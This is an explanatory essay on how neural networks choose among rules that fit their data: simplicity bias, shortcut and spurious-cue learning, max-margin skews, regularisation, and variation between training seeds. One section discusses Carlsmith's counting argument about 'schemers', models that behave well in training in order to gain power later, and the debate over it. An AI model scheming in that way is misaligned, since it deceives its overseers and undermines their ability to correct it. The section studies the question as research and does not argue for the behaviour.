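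A linear model with more features can fit the same data with a smaller norm. If the only training example has a label of 1 and a single feature with the value 0.1, the weight must be 10, so any change in that feature changes the output by ten times as much. Adding a second feature with the value 1 lets the model fit the example with weights of about 0.1 and 0.99, which reduces the norm from 10 to about 1. More generally, extra features never increase the smallest norm that fits the data, because the model can give them weights of zero.

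*Deep Double Descent*, a later paper that Hubinger summarises, found the same pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used for language models. Error could also rise and fall again during training. For models in one size range, four and a half times as much data made test performance worse, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit, which moved the threshold closer to their size. Wrong labels in the training set made the peak in error much higher.

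In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argued that among models with zero training error, larger ones are in effect simpler. If so, simplicity still matters as models grow. Commenters on the post disputed this. One pointed out that the second descent disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, as they usually do. Another noted that "simple" can mean smooth or having a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, so evidence that training favors smooth rules doesn't show that it favors rules with short descriptions.

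Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, also doubt that double descent matters much in practice. The curve appears when researchers measure complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure for neural networks. The second descent is no longer expected with suitable regularisation, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it.

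The digit experiments are more direct evidence on the effect of size, because they separate the effect of training from that of the network's structure. Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers made trained networks generalise better but had little effect on networks found at random, so the gain came from gradient descent. Adding layers made both kinds worse. Enlarging a model may therefore make its preference among fitting rules more or less helpful, depending on whether it adds width or depth. All of these results concern average error, not error on rare groups.

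### Counting arguments about learned goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument about AI systems' goals in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls a model a schemer if it behaves well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. A model that scores well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals, such as wanting to do the task or wanting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power is useful for almost all of them. More of the possible goals therefore belong to schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

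Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. Far more rules memorise the training set than generalise, because a memoriser can give almost any answers on unseen inputs, while a network that generalises has to give particular ones. By that count, training should produce memorisers. It usually doesn't, so counting the possible outcomes is not enough to predict which one training will select. Trained networks don't behave like a learner that draws uniformly from the 18 billion billion fitting rules.

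Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings, not the functions they compute. A simple function corresponds to more parameter settings than a complex one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. The reply is a good one, but it means the original argument must show more than that many long-term goals are possible. It must also show that schemers take up a large share of the parameter settings that score well. That share depends on how compactly a network can encode such a goal and the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour in training.

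Researchers can use sampling to estimate the share of parameter space that each rule occupies for seven yes/no questions, but sampling becomes infeasible for networks far smaller than a language model. Even exact shares would not settle which rule training chooses, because in Peleg and Hein's experiment, the networks that gradient descent found were not typical of the networks that fit the data.

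Hubinger also argued that simplicity favours models that run an internal search for actions that serve a goal, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce many different behaviours. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* replied that a search is short to describe only in a language with loops. A basic network uses each weight once per input, so every repetition of the loop needs its own weights, and training would have to find each set separately. Transformers have the same difficulty with steps that depend on earlier steps, though networks that feed their output back in have less of it.

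Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't assume that training picks uniformly. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think that training avoids them all. This is a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a precise probability, and evidence about which models training tends to produce could raise or lower that weight a great deal.

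### When the simplest fitting rule is wrong

In the rough calculation with 64 labels, the correct rule outweighed the wrong ones because they could fit only by luck. A rule based on a spurious cue fits because the cue systematically goes with the correct label in the training data. If that rule needs 15 bits and the correct rule needs 20, it has 2^5 = 32 times the correct rule's weight, and it keeps that advantage however many training examples both rules fit. Mingard and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their strongly biased networks, which most often learned a rule that was typically simpler than the correct one.

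*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how far the preference for simplicity goes. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class lies above zero and the other below, while a "five-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate in five bands. Each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to give the right label every time.

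To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label, and measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Shuffling all 49 slab features left the score at 1.0, while shuffling only the linear feature reduced it to 0.5. The same happened with 249 slab features. When the linear feature was missing, the networks used the slabs to reach 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn them.

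Images gave a similar result. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pairs perfectly, but used only the digit. One of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

In these tests, networks could rely on the simple feature without losing accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted all of them. Networks trained on the slabs alone scored 100% on new examples. With the noisy linear feature added, they scored 94% to 95%, and shuffling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They fitted more than 98% of the training labels, so they must have learned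 most of the exceptions to the linear feature in a way that didn't carry over to new examples. Trying many combinations of training settings didn't help. The networks could have learned a rule with a lower average error, but training still favored the simpler feature.

The datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a more general version for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

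- Once the label is known, the features are independent of one another.
- One feature separates the two classes with a single cut and a wide enough gap.
- No other feature can do so with a single cut, though at least one can with a more complicated boundary.
- The hidden layer is infinitely wide, starts from weights on a scale that lets it learn new features, and trains until it converges.

Under these and some technical conditions, the final network depends only on the first feature. It has just two types of hidden unit, and both give every other feature a weight of zero. This holds however many more complex features there are, even if any one of them would be enough to classify every example. It happens because gradient descent on such a network leads to the boundary with the widest margin relative to the size of the weights, and a single cut gives the widest such margin.

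Real features are rarely independent and real networks are finite, so Morwani and colleagues also ran tests on real photographs. They used a large pretrained network to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a network with one hidden layer on those numbers. The small network got 93.1% right in a two-class task. They then found the single direction in the space of those numbers that most affected its answers, kept each photograph's position along it, and took everything else from another photograph. Accuracy fell only to 89.9%. Measured against the other photographs' labels, accuracy was 49.5%, which is chance. A new network trained without that direction still did well, so the first network had not used information that was useful for the task.

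This shows that the network relied on very little of its input, but not that it relied on something spurious. The pretrained network had already done most of the processing, and the single direction might represent an animal's shape as easily as its background.

A simple cue can also affect a network's answer when the cue alone isn't enough to determine the label. In Du (2023), *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog. The photograph alone determined the label, but in training the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats. When test images combined digits and photographs freely, the network labelled 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as either "car" or "cat", and it labelled 99% of the dogs in that group as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49%, against 88% for a network trained only on the photographs,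 but it still distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It had used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and the photograph to choose between them. Du notes that such a strict ordering of cues may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

### Shortcuts and what a model can see

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that gives the same answer as the intended rule on every training input but has a shorter description. If a shortcut exists, a learner that returns the shortest fitting rule will never return the intended rule. The description-length bound cannot be used to detect this failure, because the shorter rule gets a slightly better guarantee.

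In the simplest example, the intended rule accepts a string if it has one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, of which the intended rule accepts only 01 and 0011. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, and nothing else" fits this data perfectly and can be shorter than a general procedure for comparing the two counts. But it rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form. Training on longer strings would help here, because the list of accepted strings would grow until the general procedure was shorter.

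Shortcuts can take forms other than a list of exceptions. In another of their examples, the intended rule accepts a graph if two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a single ring. If every rejected training graph has its marked points on two separate rings, checking only whether the points are connected also fits the training data. Adding more training graphs of the same two kinds would never rule out this shortcut.

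Yang and colleagues compared two arithmetic models, one that reads all the written working and one that reads only the current sub-problem, so the two can learn different shortcuts. To find the last digit of (2 × 2)² + 1, for example, a model has to double 2, square 4, and add 1 to the last digit of 16. The square of 4 doesn't depend on the surrounding calculation, but a model that reads all the working can still use that surrounding text as a cue.

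Let x be the full working at some step and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current sub-problem. The correct next step depends only on Π(x). Suppose a rule that uses the full working fits the training data and is shorter than the shortest fitting rule for isolated sub-problems. The central theorem states that, for at least one training example x, this rule is then right on x but wrong on Π(x) alone.

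The proof is by contradiction. If the rule were right on Π(x) for every training example, it would be a fitting rule for isolated sub-problems and shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible. So removing only the surrounding text makes the model fail on a sub-problem that it solved correctly in training.

The theorem's condition can't hold if the training data already include every sub-problem on its own, because any rule that fits the data must then solve those correctly. In that case the theorem doesn't prove that the model will fail, but the model could still learn some other rule that depends on the context. The theorem is also about description lengths, and gradient descent doesn't literally search for the shortest description. We therefore need experiments to show whether real networks behave this way.

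The table gives the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' two models on new expressions, all with single-digit answers. It groups the expressions by the length of their working, measured as a multiple of the 595-token training limit.

| Length of working | Model that reads everything | Model that reads the current sub-problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
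| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Beyond three times the limit, the model that reads everything does no better than picking one of the ten digits at random. The other model gets worse only when the working is very long. Yang and colleagues attribute the largest drop to sub-problems that are longer than any in training.

The first model might simply handle long texts badly, so these figures don't show that it had learned a shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore planted cues that matched the answer in training and then broke the match in testing. One cue was a number deep in the working that always equalled the final answer. Once the match was broken, the model that reads everything got 7.0% right, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted number. The other model, which had no access to the number, got 87.3% right. Another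 cue was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text, and the model that reads everything followed it in 90.3% of cases. Across all six planted cues, this model got at least 99.7% right before the match was broken and at most 14.7% afterwards. Its answers agreed with the cue between 69.7% and 99.3% of the time, so most of its errors were not random.

Limiting what a model can see works here because the designers knew that a sub-problem's answer never depends on the text around it. For cows and camels, the equivalent would be to remove the background before training, which requires someone to know already that the background is misleading.

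## Why do models use a misleading cue when the right one is enough?

Networks often rely on a misleading cue because it is simpler than the core feature, the part of the input that determines the right answer wherever people use the model. In other cases, such as the smudged cows, the core feature is too weak to settle the answer. But models also use misleading cues when the core feature is simple and always right, which neither explanation covers.

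Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this question using tasks that a classifier ought to find easy. The core feature predicts every label and has the same distribution in training and testing, and a straight boundary can separate the classes. The misleading cue takes only two values in training, matches the label only some of the time, and is connected to the core feature only through the label.

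In one task, a model must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Nagarajan and colleagues passed each image through 50,000 fixed random units, which let a linear classifier separate the two classes. They then appended one number, 100 or −100, and each value tended to go with one class. In the test data, they reversed this link. The more reliable the cue had been in training, the lower the test accuracy was, even though the digit alone was always enough to tell the classes apart.

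### A case where the classifier ignores the cue

The sign of a weighted sum of the inputs determines a linear classifier's prediction, for example positive for "cow" and negative for "camel". An example's margin is the size of that sum, counted as negative if the prediction is wrong. Usually many sets of weights classify every training example correctly. The max-margin classifier uses the weights with the smallest norm (here the square root of the sum of squared weights) that give every example a margin of at least 1. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this classifier, so researchers study it instead of the training process.

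Suppose shape scores 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and background scores 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Let w_core be the weight on shape and w_sp the weight on background. Animals on their usual background require w_core + w_sp ≥ 1, and the exceptions, such as cows on sand, require w_core − w_sp ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w_core ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest weights is w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0.

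The classifier ignores the background completely, even if only one photograph in a million is an exception, because the max-margin solution depends on which points are present, not how often each occurs. Without any exceptions, only the first condition would apply, and the smallest-norm solution would put a weight of 0.5 on each feature. This example has the same four groups as the real task, but it doesn't reproduce the failure.

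### Geometric skew

In real datasets, some animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the hardest cow has a shape score of 0.1 on grass and 0.5 on sand, while the hardest camel has a score of −0.1 on sand and −0.5 on grass. A difference in this direction is likely when cows on sand and camels on grass are rare, because a larger group is more likely to include a very hard case.

A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 10 to give the hardest cow on grass a margin of 1. If it also uses the background, the margin conditions become 0.1 w_core + w_sp ≥ 1 and 0.5 w_core − w_sp ≥ 1. The smallest-norm solution is then w_core = 3.33 and w_sp = 0.67, with a norm of 3.4 instead of 10. This classifier labels every training photograph correctly, but it misclassifies new photographs if the background is unusual and the shape score is below 0.2.

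Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. In general, let r be the norm needed to fit only the exceptions from the core feature, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole training set that way. If the cue takes the values 1 and −1, their first theorem puts the max-margin classifier's weight on it between these limits:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.04, the lower limit is 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so a training example with the minimum margin of 1 would be misclassified. When r = 1, fitting the exceptions is as hard as fitting everything, and the upper limit is 0. A stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions, which makes r smaller and raises the lower limit towards 1.

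Both limits on the cue's weight, w_sp, come from comparing the norms of different classifiers. One classifier uses the cue for the majority and the core feature for the exceptions. Because the cue counts against the exceptions, the core feature has to give them a margin of about 2, which takes about twice the norm needed to fit them alone. Any classifier with w_sp below 1 must still get a margin of 1 − w_sp from the core feature on every example. If that takes a larger norm than the first classifier has, it can't be the minimum-norm solution, so w_sp can't be too small. The upper limit holds because the core feature has to give the exceptions a margin of 1 + w_sp, and this can't take a larger norm than ignoring the cue.

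The theorem is meant to show the direction of the effect, and its limits are loose. In the example with the hard cows, where r is 0.2, the limits allow any weight from 0.11 to 4, while the actual weight is 0.67. The proof supports a tighter lower limit, close to 1 − 2r, which is 0.92 at r = 0.04. The full version of the theorem also includes small constants that matter when the cue is weak, because a weak cue needs a large weight to have any effect.

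The argument depends on classifiers needing larger norms to fit larger samples. Nagarajan and colleagues found this pattern for linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, but they don't prove that it must hold. They suspect the norm grows because larger samples include rarer and harder examples. In neural networks, they found that the distance the weights moved from their starting values also grew with sample size, though it levelled off in one setup with a decreasing learning rate.

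They found the same failure outside image classification, in survey data on obesity. They chose training examples so that using public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for only 10. A max-margin classifier with 20 features got 99.5% right on test cases where this cue matched the label but 57.2% where it didn't. When trained on the original data, where public transport use had almost no connection with obesity, the classifier gave that feature very little weight and classified the whole test set correctly.

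A misleading cue can be harder to spot than a background. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted about 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, about 20 of them green and the rest blue. The tint was unrelated to the animal, yet a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test photograph was green. Their explanation is that the difference between the green and blue channels also contains a picture of the animal, and this picture changes sign when the tint changes. A rule based on this difference works for almost every training photograph, and the network can fit the few green ones separately.

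### Memorising the exceptions through noise

The digit classifier had 50,000 features, but a model doesn't need to be overparameterised to fail in this way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a linear model with fewer weights than training examples can do so too. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers. One always equals the label (1 or −1), another is a cue (10 or −10) whose sign matches the label's 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise.

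The model trained on 1,000 examples until it classified all of them correctly. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, it got under 40% right. It scored about 90% on examples where the cue matched the label and about 30% on those where it didn't.

As in the four-point case, the core feature has the same strength in every example here, so no example is harder than another. The difference is the noise. With 298 random numbers per example, the model can find weights that raise the margins of the roughly 100 training exceptions without lowering the others much. It can then use the cue for the remaining examples, which takes only a small weight because the cue has size 10. What the model memorised doesn't help with new exceptions, because their noise is unrelated to the noise in the old ones.

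Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the core feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, each exception has enough noise features, and the cue is large enough. They also prove that when there are fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must use the core feature alone. So the data contain enough information to identify the right rule, but the preference for a maximum margin leads training away from it.

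### Statistical skew

Duplicating a photograph doesn't change the max-margin classifier, but it does change the path gradient descent takes to reach it. When all weights start at zero, every example has the same influence on the first step. Examples where the cue matches the label push the cue's weight up, and exceptions push it down. If a share p of the examples match, the net push is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the cue's weight at first grows 0.8 times as fast as the core feature's weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting dependence on the cue a statistical skew.

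Later steps correct this very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the classifier gets better at fitting the data. For the four-point example, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly under an exponential loss and very small steps:

w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

where t is training time. The cue's weight never goes back down. With p = 0.9 it rises to about 1.1 and stays there, and its relative influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing. The table follows from these formulas.

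| Training time t | Cue weight as a share of core weight, p = 0.9 | Cue weight as a share of core weight, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 96% |
| 100 | 26% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 30% |
| 100,000,000 | 6% | 14% |

The cue's share of the output falls roughly as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time t. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for all their easy tasks when there is no geometric skew. Their upper bound on the share is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t, and their lower bound also falls as 1/ln t. Both bounds are zero when p = 0.5.

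In the four-point example, the core feature's weight is always larger than the cue's, so the classifier still gets all four kinds of photograph right. The remaining weight on the cue can cause errors when the core feature is faint or the cue is stronger than in training. At t = 10,000 and p = 0.9, the classifier labels a cow on sand "camel" if its shape score is below about 0.13.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove geometric skew. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two copies of each, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. These 60,000 images formed a control set with neither geometric nor statistical skew. For the second training set, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Both sets contain the same distinct images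 and differ only in how often the matching ones appear.

The network trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy when the cue changed in testing. A similar experiment with coloured lines added to CIFAR-10 photographs gave the same result. But the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set also lost some accuracy when the cue changed. Since that set has neither skew, something else about how networks learn must contribute, and the theory for linear classifiers doesn't explain what. Nagarajan and colleagues think the two skews probably cover every way that gradient-trained linear models can fail on the easy tasks.

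### Why the best regularisation leaves some of the cue in

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and the blue water behind it. The correct output is a weighted sum of the core part's values plus random noise, so the background adds no information about the output once the boat is known.

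Researchers measure how much a model relies on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and keeping the water. They calculate the covariance, C, between the model's output for this mixed image and the original image's label. The new object is unrelated to the original label, so a positive C can come only from the background. C also limits how accurate the model can be when objects and backgrounds are paired at random. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on these random pairings is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 for C = 0.6.

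With more examples than features and no regularisation, C is zero on average. Ordinary least squares finds the true weights plus an error that depends only on the noise in the labels, and on average this error doesn't push the background's weight up or down.

Ridge regularisation changes this by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. Suppose the core part and the cue are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the true weights are 1 and 0, and data are unlimited. With λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are 0.81 on the core part and 0.14 on the cue. The penalty shrinks the core weight, and a small weight on the cue recovers part of the lost accuracy while adding little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on squared weights. C is then 0.11. It rises to 0.19 at λ = 1 and falls to 0.05 at λ = 10, where both weights are so small that the model hardly responds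 to either input.

In this example the penalty only does harm, because unlimited data average out the noise. With a limited sample, a small penalty reduces the average error by keeping the weights from fitting noise in the labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data per feature and mutually uncorrelated core features, the λ that minimizes average error lies in a range where C is positive and increases with λ. A developer who chooses λ by testing on held-out data from the training distribution will therefore get a model that uses the cue to some extent.

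C is larger when the cue correlates closely with the core part and when the cue's variation is concentrated in a few directions, which is the paper's measure of simplicity. Bombari and Mondelli varied the second property in CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks by "whitening" the backgrounds, which spreads the backgrounds' variation more evenly across directions. With less whitening, C was larger and test error was lower, so relying on the background was useful on this test distribution.

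Whether regularisation helps depends on what training would have found without it. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, the unpenalised solution already ignores the cue on average, and the penalty makes it depend on the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest the same kind of penalty as a remedy for statistical skew. In their classification tasks, unpenalised training takes extremely long to reach a solution that ignores the cue, and training with the penalty reaches one sooner.

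### Why overparameterisation acts like regularisation

When Bombari and Mondelli trained a large two-layer network on coloured digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analyse a random features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while only the output weights are trained. They prove that if this network has many more units than training examples, its predictions closely match those of a linear model with a ridge penalty of

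(2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) × (λ/μ₁²).

Here 2d is the number of input features, n is the number of examples, p is now the number of units, and λ is the penalty applied to the network. The constant μ₁ measures how much of each unit's response is linear, and μ̃ measures the rest. The first term is positive even when λ = 0.

This happens because the non-linear parts of many random responses nearly cancel out in comparisons between different examples, but not when an example is compared with itself. The network can therefore fit the noise in each training label by adjusting its output for that example almost separately from the others. Its linear part doesn't have to fit every label exactly, so it ends up as if it had been fitted with a ridge penalty, which allows some error.

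Bombari and Mondelli checked the formula with 2,000 examples and two types of unit. For tanh, a standard unit, the effective penalty was about 0.05 and C was clearly positive with λ = 0. For a nearly linear unit, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and C was close to zero.

The number of units appears only in the second term. Once the network has many more units than there are training examples, adding units doesn't raise the effective penalty, so this analysis gives no reason to expect further widening to increase reliance on the cue. More training examples reduce the first term.

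### Beyond linear models

These theorems all describe models that are linear or behave as if they were. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues prove their results for linear classifiers. Bombari and Mondelli's formula for C assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that depend linearly on the core part, and a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features. Their result about wide networks allows more general data but assumes that the first layer is not trained, whereas ordinary networks learn their own features. Experiments with trained networks show effects in the direction the theory predicts, which is weaker support than a proof.

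*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies the max-margin argument to features that networks have learned. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal features. If those features have 100 times as much variance in one direction as in another, the probe can get the same effect on its outputs from the first direction with a squared weight one hundredth as large. Whitening makes the variance equal in all directions, which removes this advantage.

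On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which land birds and water birds usually appear against matching backgrounds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 percentage points. This supports the idea that directions that were easy for the model to use had carried the background. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the cue is a negation word, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be an easy feature to use there, and may sometimes be needed for the right answer.

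*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how learning one feature can hold back another in a two-layer network where both layers learn. The core feature, which determines the right answer, is whether two yes/no features differ. The cue is a single yes/no feature, so it is easier to learn than the core feature, and in this respect the problem differs from the original puzzle. The cue's weights grow exponentially at first. Once the network gets most examples right by using the cue, those examples produce only tiny gradients, so the network has little left to learn the core feature from. After about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature without the cue, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions.

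The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of input features grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger, fixed shares, some units learned the core feature later in training while others kept the cue, and the network could eventually classify both groups correctly. In the paper's simplified equations for a single unit, the core feature's weight grows at a rate of about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, but only about 0.014, almost 30 times slower, when 0.1% are.

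## How differently do equally accurate models behave?

A developer can find out how much a learned rule depends on chance by training the same model again with a different random seed. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same data, changing only the seed or some other choice that shouldn't matter, and confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test set. Then they compared the copies on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover. A stress test might measure accuracy on one group of people, use inputs from a new source, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

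Early case counts don't determine the peak in the epidemic model, but epidemiologists can fill the gap with outside evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious. Nobody can list everything that the data leave undetermined in a neural network. Copies trained from different random seeds reveal some of it when they behave differently, but a handful of copies will learn only a few of the rules that training could produce.

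### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million photographs, by training each copy further on ImageNet. One group of stress tests uses damaged versions of the ImageNet test photographs, such as pixelated ones. Another test, ObjectNet, uses new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

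| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically score about 11 points apart on a test where the average is under 20%. On ordinary photographs, the gap would be about half a point. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do well on damaged ones. BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on every test, and its scores varied less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones.

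The copies also disagree about individual photographs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT the figures were 6% and 25%. Part of the rise comes from the choice of categories, because copies of ResNet-50 already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from the 113 categories that ObjectNet also covers. ObjectNet is also harder. ResNet-50 gets 24% of ImageNet and 74% of ObjectNet wrong, so its disagreement rate is about two-thirds of its error rate on both. For BiT the ratio is about half on both. Models that are often wrong have many chances to be wrong in different ways, so the 51% figure alone does not show that unusual settings reveal differences in the rules the copies learned.

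A mathematical result in the same paper gives a clearer reason to expect equally accurate models to have different weaknesses. It concerns random features models, which are simple networks in which only the output weights are trained. Two such networks with different random first layers have almost the same average error. But for each network, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, can roughly triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

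### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

Some differences in score between copies depend on which images happen to be in the test set. Two models can be equally accurate over all possible photographs but make mistakes on different ones, so one will usually score slightly higher on any particular test set, and the order could reverse on another.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but some pairs of networks differed by more than a percentage point. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network was no better than average there. Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracies had a standard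 deviation of 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 for their test-set scores, so about 95% of the variance in scores was noise.

A property that trained networks approximately have accounts for this. If 30% of copies label a certain kind of image "cat", then about 30% of those images really are cats. Take a task with two possible answers, and let q be the share of copies that answer yes to some kind of image. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that two random copies disagree. So the copies' disagreement rate equals their error rate. If all copies are equally good, the variance of their scores on n test images is

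error rate / 2n.

With 5% error and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. It closely matched the observed spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10. The property doesn't hold exactly, because the ImageNet copies of ResNet-50 and BiT disagree less often than they make errors.

The same method can separate noise from real differences on unusual images. In 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on a collection of sketches. The differences on sketches are real but small, since the best and worst of 50 networks would be little more than a point apart. The standard deviation in the pixelation result was much larger, at 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors can't produce more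 than about 0.18 points.

Controlling one source of randomness does little to make the copies alike. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images after long training, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

For some training methods, the seed also changes average accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a small task of recognising paraphrases. The true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The differences were more extreme in *Projected Distillation* (2026), where three language models trained by the same method solved 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% of the problems in a mathematics test. Drawing fresh answers from one fixed model changed its score by only about a fiftieth as much.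 Such models are not equally accurate, and an ordinary test can identify the bad one.

The effect of measurement noise depends on what researchers measure. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining an image generator changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did. In a reinforcement-learning task, where a model learns by trial and error, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) attributed 16% of the variance between seeds to evaluation noise for one type of network and 37% for another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied labels for how difficult each training problem is for a language model, and found that noise caused most of the disagreement between seeds. Models from different seeds often led to different labels, but relabelling with fresh answers from one fixed model reproduced 74% to 81% of that disagreement. Differences between seeds are therefore hard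 to interpret until researchers have repeated the measurement on a single model.

### Medical, genetic and language models

Sampling noise is a particular problem in medicine, where test sets for unusual cases are small. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The copies' scores varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test set. But the new camera provided only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, and sampling noise alone would make its scores spread about 3.6 times as widely. A statistical test intended to account for the difference in sample size still gave evidence that the variation was really greater on the new camera (p = 0.007).

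The copies' predicted risks show the same pattern. For the four familiar cameras, two of the copies were almost identical in how closely their predicted risks matched the actual rates of disease, but they clearly differed for the new camera.

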